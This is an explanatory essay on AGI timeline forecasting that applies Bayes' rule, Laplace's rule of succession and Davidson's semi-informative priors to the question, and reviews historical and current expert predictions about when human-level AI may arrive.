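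Marblestone also thinks each area of the cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. LLMs mainly predict forwards, though they can learn to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence. He calls the loss functions a hunch and says repeatedly that nobody knows how the cortex learns, so these are proposals for research rather than findings.

Byrnes and Marblestone hold overlapping views, but Byrnes looks for the brain's secret mainly in how the cortex learns, and Marblestone mainly in how the rest of the brain steers what the cortex learns. One of Byrnes's commenters, who has modelled the deeper parts of the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that AGI will probably be an LLM with some extra parts. Another commenter quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's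 secrets, and adds that several new designs, including Mamba, match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Someone else replies that all these designs may share a weakness. Until researchers agree on which feature of the brain is missing from AI, the claim that AGI needs a brain-like method will be very hard to test.

Byrnes still guesses that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", though he isn't confident. He expects the new method to need so little computing power that someone could train a human-level system on a single gaming graphics card. He defends this claim elsewhere, but most AI researchers would find it extreme. He thinks that once the method begins to do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence (AI that is much better than people at essentially everything) could take 30 person-years of work or less.

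One commenter argues that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's method yet, so there is no strong reason to expect it to in the next five or ten years, and we can relax if LLMs stall. Another replies that researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of thinking, and estimates that one such training run cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the second commenter doesn't think such considerations alone justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

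That figure seems more reasonable than Byrnes's confidence that LLMs can't get there. But his scenario gives a reason not to be reassured by slow progress. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, so on his view we would see a long period of unimpressive results whether AGI was three years away or thirty.

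## Working out how far slow progress should change a forecast

Someone who expects AGI soon should probably become less confident on learning that AI still doesn't learn as people do. People who argue from slow progress draw a much stronger conclusion, that AGI isn't near. We can use probability theory to work out what someone has to believe for the gap between AI and the brain to justify a large change in their forecast, though we can't use it to settle who is right.

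### What the gap is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence. Let AGI be "near" if it arrives within ten years and "far" if it comes later or never, and let the "gap" be the observation that AI still lacks brain-like learning. Then

$$P(\text{near}\mid\text{gap}) = \frac{P(\text{gap}\mid\text{near})\,P(\text{near})}{P(\text{gap}\mid\text{near})\,P(\text{near}) + P(\text{gap}\mid\text{far})\,P(\text{far})}$$

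The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose we put the chance that AGI is near at 30% before considering the gap, and that we would see the gap 95% of the time if AGI were far. In 1,000 such worlds, AGI is near in 300 and far in 700, and 665 of the far worlds show the gap. If 80% of the near worlds also show it, that adds 240, for a total of 905. Since we see the gap, our world is one of these 905, so the chance that AGI is near is 240/905, or about 27%. If only 20% of the near worlds show the gap, the chance is 60/725, or about 8%.

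The likelihood ratio is the probability of the gap if AGI is near, divided by its probability if AGI is far. The ratio is 0.84 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. When the ratio is close to 1, the evidence should hardly change the forecast, however striking it is. A sceptic who accurately lists many differences between AI and the brain has shown that the gap exists, but not that it would be smaller if AGI were near.

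Whether the gap between AI and brain-like learning would be smaller if AGI were near depends on whether AGI needs such learning and whether that learning would arrive gradually. If AGI doesn't need it, the gap could stay wide even after AGI arrives. If AGI does need it but one discovery could supply it, the gap would look much the same until shortly before AGI. Steven Byrnes expects something like this. We should expect much of the gap to have closed by now only if AGI needs brain-like learning and researchers acquire it gradually.

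Most people are unsure about both points, and the rule can account for this. Suppose someone gives brain-like learning a 50% chance of being necessary and, if it is, a 50% chance of arriving gradually, which makes a 25% chance that both are true. If we would see the gap 20% of the time in that case and 95% of the time otherwise, we would see it in about 76% of worlds where AGI is near, and the forecast falls from 30% to 26%. If the person raises both chances to 80%, it falls to 17%. "Gradually" also needs a timescale. If researchers take fifteen years to build up brain-like learning, the work should be well under way today in any world where AGI is near, but if they take three, AGI could arrive in nine years with no visible progress today.

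The Effective Altruism Forum essay that stressed slow learning put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. Under the rule, someone who moved from 30% to 1 in 1,000 because of the gap alone would have to believe that only about one near world in 450 would show it. Hardly anyone could be that sure how AGI will come about. Someone with such a low forecast must have started far below 30% or be relying on other evidence too.

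It is easy to count the same evidence more than once. If one missing mechanism explains poor sample efficiency, the lack of continual learning and a score of zero for memory storage, the three are closer to a single piece of evidence. Suppose each has a likelihood ratio of 0.21. Applying that ratio once reduces a probability of 30% to about 8%, while treating the three as independent reduces it to 0.4%. With a shared cause, the right answer is closer to 8%.

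The gap between AI and brain-like intelligence matters far less for the forecast that AI will soon become much more useful, because a model doesn't need to learn like a brain to write software or check invoices. Suppose someone is 80% confident in that forecast, and thinks the chance of seeing the gap is 90% if the forecast is true and 95% if it is false. Seeing the gap should then lower their confidence to 79%.

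### Seventy years without AGI

The long wait is evidence too, even for someone who knows nothing about how AI works. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a way to handle this kind of evidence. He asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession treats each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every possible chance is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

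For AGI, we can treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial. With 70 failures, the chance of success next year is 1/72. The chance of failing ten more times in a row is

$$\frac{71}{72}\times\frac{72}{73}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81} = \frac{71}{81}$$

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels out. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%. Lindy's Law gives nearly the same answer, 10/80, for something that has gone on for 70 years.

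A forecast of 12% is not very sceptical, and faults in Laplace's rule make even that too high. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. These odds would have been unreasonable in 1956, since ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

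Davidson's solution is to choose a more realistic chance of success for the first trial. If this is 1 in $N$, and $n$ trials have failed, then the chance of success within the next $t$ trials is

$$P = \frac{t}{N + n + t - 1}$$

when we keep Laplace's single imaginary success. Laplace's rule is the case where $N = 2$. The table shows what the formula gives after 70 years of failure.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance within the next ten years |
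|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

The middle column shows that seventy years of failure do not prove AGI is remote. A person who began with a chance of 1 in 300 a year would have thought seventy years of failure likely, so the failures only lower the chance to 1 in 370. The forecasts in the last column are low mainly because the person thought AGI would be difficult before anyone had tried to build it. Davidson draws the same conclusion, and says that a forecast below about 5% for 2036 would have to come from an initial belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

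He prefers 1 in 300 for the first year, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He bases this on comparisons with other things that might resemble AGI. He lists eleven ambitious goals that scientists and engineers eventually achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusts for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also notes that mathematicians settle about one in 170 of their well-known open conjectures each year, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He calls all these comparisons weak and says that someone could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

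Counting years may also be a mistake, because far more people work on AI now than in 1970 and they have vastly more computing power, so a year of research today probably achieves more than a year did then. Davidson therefore tries two other kinds of trial: a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI, and a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, which makes each doubling of that power about 70 trials. Both quantities have grown quickly, so many trials fit into a short time. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. After combining the three and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

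A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of any precise figure, because nobody can say whether the first attempt at AGI was the Dartmouth workshop, the perceptron or something much more recent. Davidson tested other starting dates and found that they matter little if the first-trial probability is low.

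A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the method ignores everything researchers have achieved. It would give the same forecast if AI in 2026 could still only play simple board games. He meant the result as a starting point for people to revise using other evidence, and there has been plenty since 2021. If we start with 2.6% and decide that the advances of the past five years were ten times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, the chance rises to 21%. If we think they were only twice as likely, it rises to 5%. Nobody can measure this ratio, and much of the disagreement about AGI is about how large it is.

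### Optimists who were wrong

The best-known forecasts from AI's early years were much too optimistic. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said he expected that within 10 or 15 years laboratories would produce something not too far from the robots of science fiction. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

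The early AI researchers were leading experts and had seen real successes, such as programs that proved theorems in logic, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they had misjudged what those successes meant. He criticised what he called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that any success, however small, is a first step on a continuous path to the goal. Someone who climbs a tree is a little closer to the Moon, but climbing taller trees will never get them there. In terms of Bayes' rule, a successful climb has a likelihood ratio of 1, because people can climb trees just as easily whether or not they are about to reach the Moon.

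In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had produced little of what its supporters had promised, and research funding shrank in Britain and the United States. Money became scarce again in the late 1980s, after companies found that expert systems, which imitated specialists by following hand-written rules, cost too much to maintain. These periods, called AI winters, show that disappointed funders can slow research by withdrawing money, and today's rapid progress could end that way.

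Simon, Shannon and Minsky were unusually optimistic, though, and we remember the boldest forecasts partly because they were so wrong. When the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American colleagues in 1972 how long it would take to build machines with adult human intelligence, most of them split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

The same is true of recent forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and found that only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The failures included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and, from Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A collection of the loudest predictions will contain many rash ones,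 so the result is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### Sceptics who were wrong

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to one. He insisted he had only been describing the programs of the time. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said a computer might take a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players nineteen years later.

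Mathematics is the most dramatic recent case. Todd reports that the median respondent to a survey of AI researchers at the end of 2024 didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Mathematicians may need years to validate it, but AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, predicted something of this kind in July 2025.

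Many of these sceptics thought that Go or original mathematics would require something close to human understanding. Each time a system gains such an ability without that understanding, we have a little more reason to doubt that other abilities need it. But the sceptics were wrong about what AI could do, which isn't evidence that AI has begun to learn as people do.

Large groups of forecasters have also tended to expect too little AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on standard tests, and superforecasters did so by more. Superforecasters were still about as accurate as the experts overall,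 according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covered all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, including some on climate change and nuclear war.

People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting test scores, but not revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion.

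Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks the tests leave out most of what matters. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore a poor way to decide whose AGI forecast to believe.

### When an advance feels far away

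In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was only a remote chance, perhaps 10%, of starting a nuclear chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he led the team that did it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, used both examples in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, to argue that an advance can feel remote even to the people about to make it, because they know everything that isn't working and can't see the solution until they have it.

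He also described a conference where someone asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do in the next two years. The panel hesitated, although some members had just said confidently that AGI was decades away. One of the two answers was that a robot wouldn't put away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, which was correct. The other was that no program would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Language models reached about 90% in 2019, around when the two years ended.

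An obvious criticism is that Yudkowsky chose his examples knowing how they ended. Researchers have also felt that practical fusion power was decades away, and for more than half a century they have been right. If experts feel that an advance is remote whether or not it is, the feeling has a likelihood ratio near 1 and deserves little weight. That isn't a reason to think AGI is near, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it was.

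In 2021 Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, criticised the broader claim in Yudkowsky's essay, that nothing would ever make it socially acceptable for everyone to take AGI seriously at once, as a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave a building. Grace replied that people often respond to danger without an alarm, and that opinion can shift gradually as evidence accumulates. Measurements can supply some of that evidence. Someone who had plotted the power-to-weight ratio of engines in 1901, as Kokotajlo did much later, might have had a better idea of when people would fly than Wilbur Wright did when he was discouraged.

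The example of Wilbur Wright fits AI less well than it did in 2017, because many of the people building the most advanced systems now say that AGI feels close. They could be making the same mistake as Simon and Minsky.

### What forecasters expect now

Published dates for human-level AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, but they refer to different things. AI Impacts asked 1,580 researchers about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about office work and other mainly non-physical jobs. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is mostly about an "automated coder", which its forecasters define as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather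 lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives the view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

| Who | When they answered | What they were predicting | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median AI researcher | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Median AI researcher | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
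| Median expert on the institute's panel | Spring 2026 | AI beats most professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |

The first two rows come from the same survey. Their questions sound alike but the answers are 56 years apart, which supports Hanson's complaint that researchers' dates are inconsistent. The direction of change may be more informative than the date. The median answer to the first question was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and its organisers think it includes too few people from the leading AI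 companies. It also predates nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition, an AI has to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The question is whether most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

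People often quote the year 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive this century. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Under the same condition, the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2039, which implies about 20% overall. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it suggests that the panel's chance of AGI within ten years is somewhat below 20%. That is less than the 30% used in the example of Bayes' rule but far above the 1 in 1,000 of the strictest sceptics.

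The panel may be too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

### How the earliest dates work

Kokotajlo and Lifland's dates are much earlier partly because they are for an automated coder, which could still be bad at law, teaching or nursing, and may not need to learn as people do. They expect AGI to come later. In August 2026 they and their colleague Brendan Halstead published *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which moved their dates slightly earlier and explained a new method. The method relies on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they track the uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially.

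Kokotajlo's median guesses are that the uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. This takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder at around May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considers 1.04 about the lowest plausible value for today's uplift. Starting from that value and keeping his other guesses moves the date to spring 2030. If uplift minus 1 instead took ten months to double, the date would also be in early 2030. He finds it reassuring that two other methods, which use company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave almost the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the update says its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming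 their existing beliefs.

The update also states that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, mostly because of things the model might have left out.

Other forecasts are harder to check. The investor Nathan Benaich's October 2026 *State of AI Report* ends its list of predictions for the following year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell whether the prediction came true. Hassabis has a definition, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a test he has proposed. Researchers would train a system only on what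 people knew by 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915.

Hassabis has changed his forecast quickly. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years away. He has said he uses urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously, so his dates may not be purely predictions. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg, Hassabis's DeepMind co-founder, had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

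Forecasters tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks well-known individuals and finds that they shortened their AGI timelines in 2023 and 2024, mostly lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in the first months of 2026. Some of this is a proper response to new models. But AI's long-term prospects can hardly have worsened and then improved so neatly, so forecasters probably give too much weight to the latest news.

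### People who see the gap and still expect AGI soon

In April 2026 Hassabis listed continual learning and memory among the problems researchers still had to solve. Six months later he was predicting AGI in two to three years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a similar combination of views in an October poll of 103 researchers. About 52% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said that it already existed or was at most five years away. These add up to 118%, so at least 18% must have given both answers.

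The two answers can be consistent. Someone who expects the breakthrough soon, or thinks one good idea would be enough, would put the probability of seeing the gap even if AGI were near at close to 80% or 95%, while a sceptic would put it closer to 20%. They could agree about every difference between an LLM and a brain and still make forecasts for AGI that are decades apart, so describing the differences in more detail won't settle the argument. Evidence about how brain-like learning arrives would do more to settle it. If models began to retain a little of what they learned each month, and then more, that would suggest a gradual process with some way to go.

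The experts on the institute's panel know that LLMs don't keep learning after training, and they presumably took this into account when they put the chance at somewhat under 20%. Anyone who adopts their figure and then lowers it because AI doesn't learn like a brain is counting that limitation twice.
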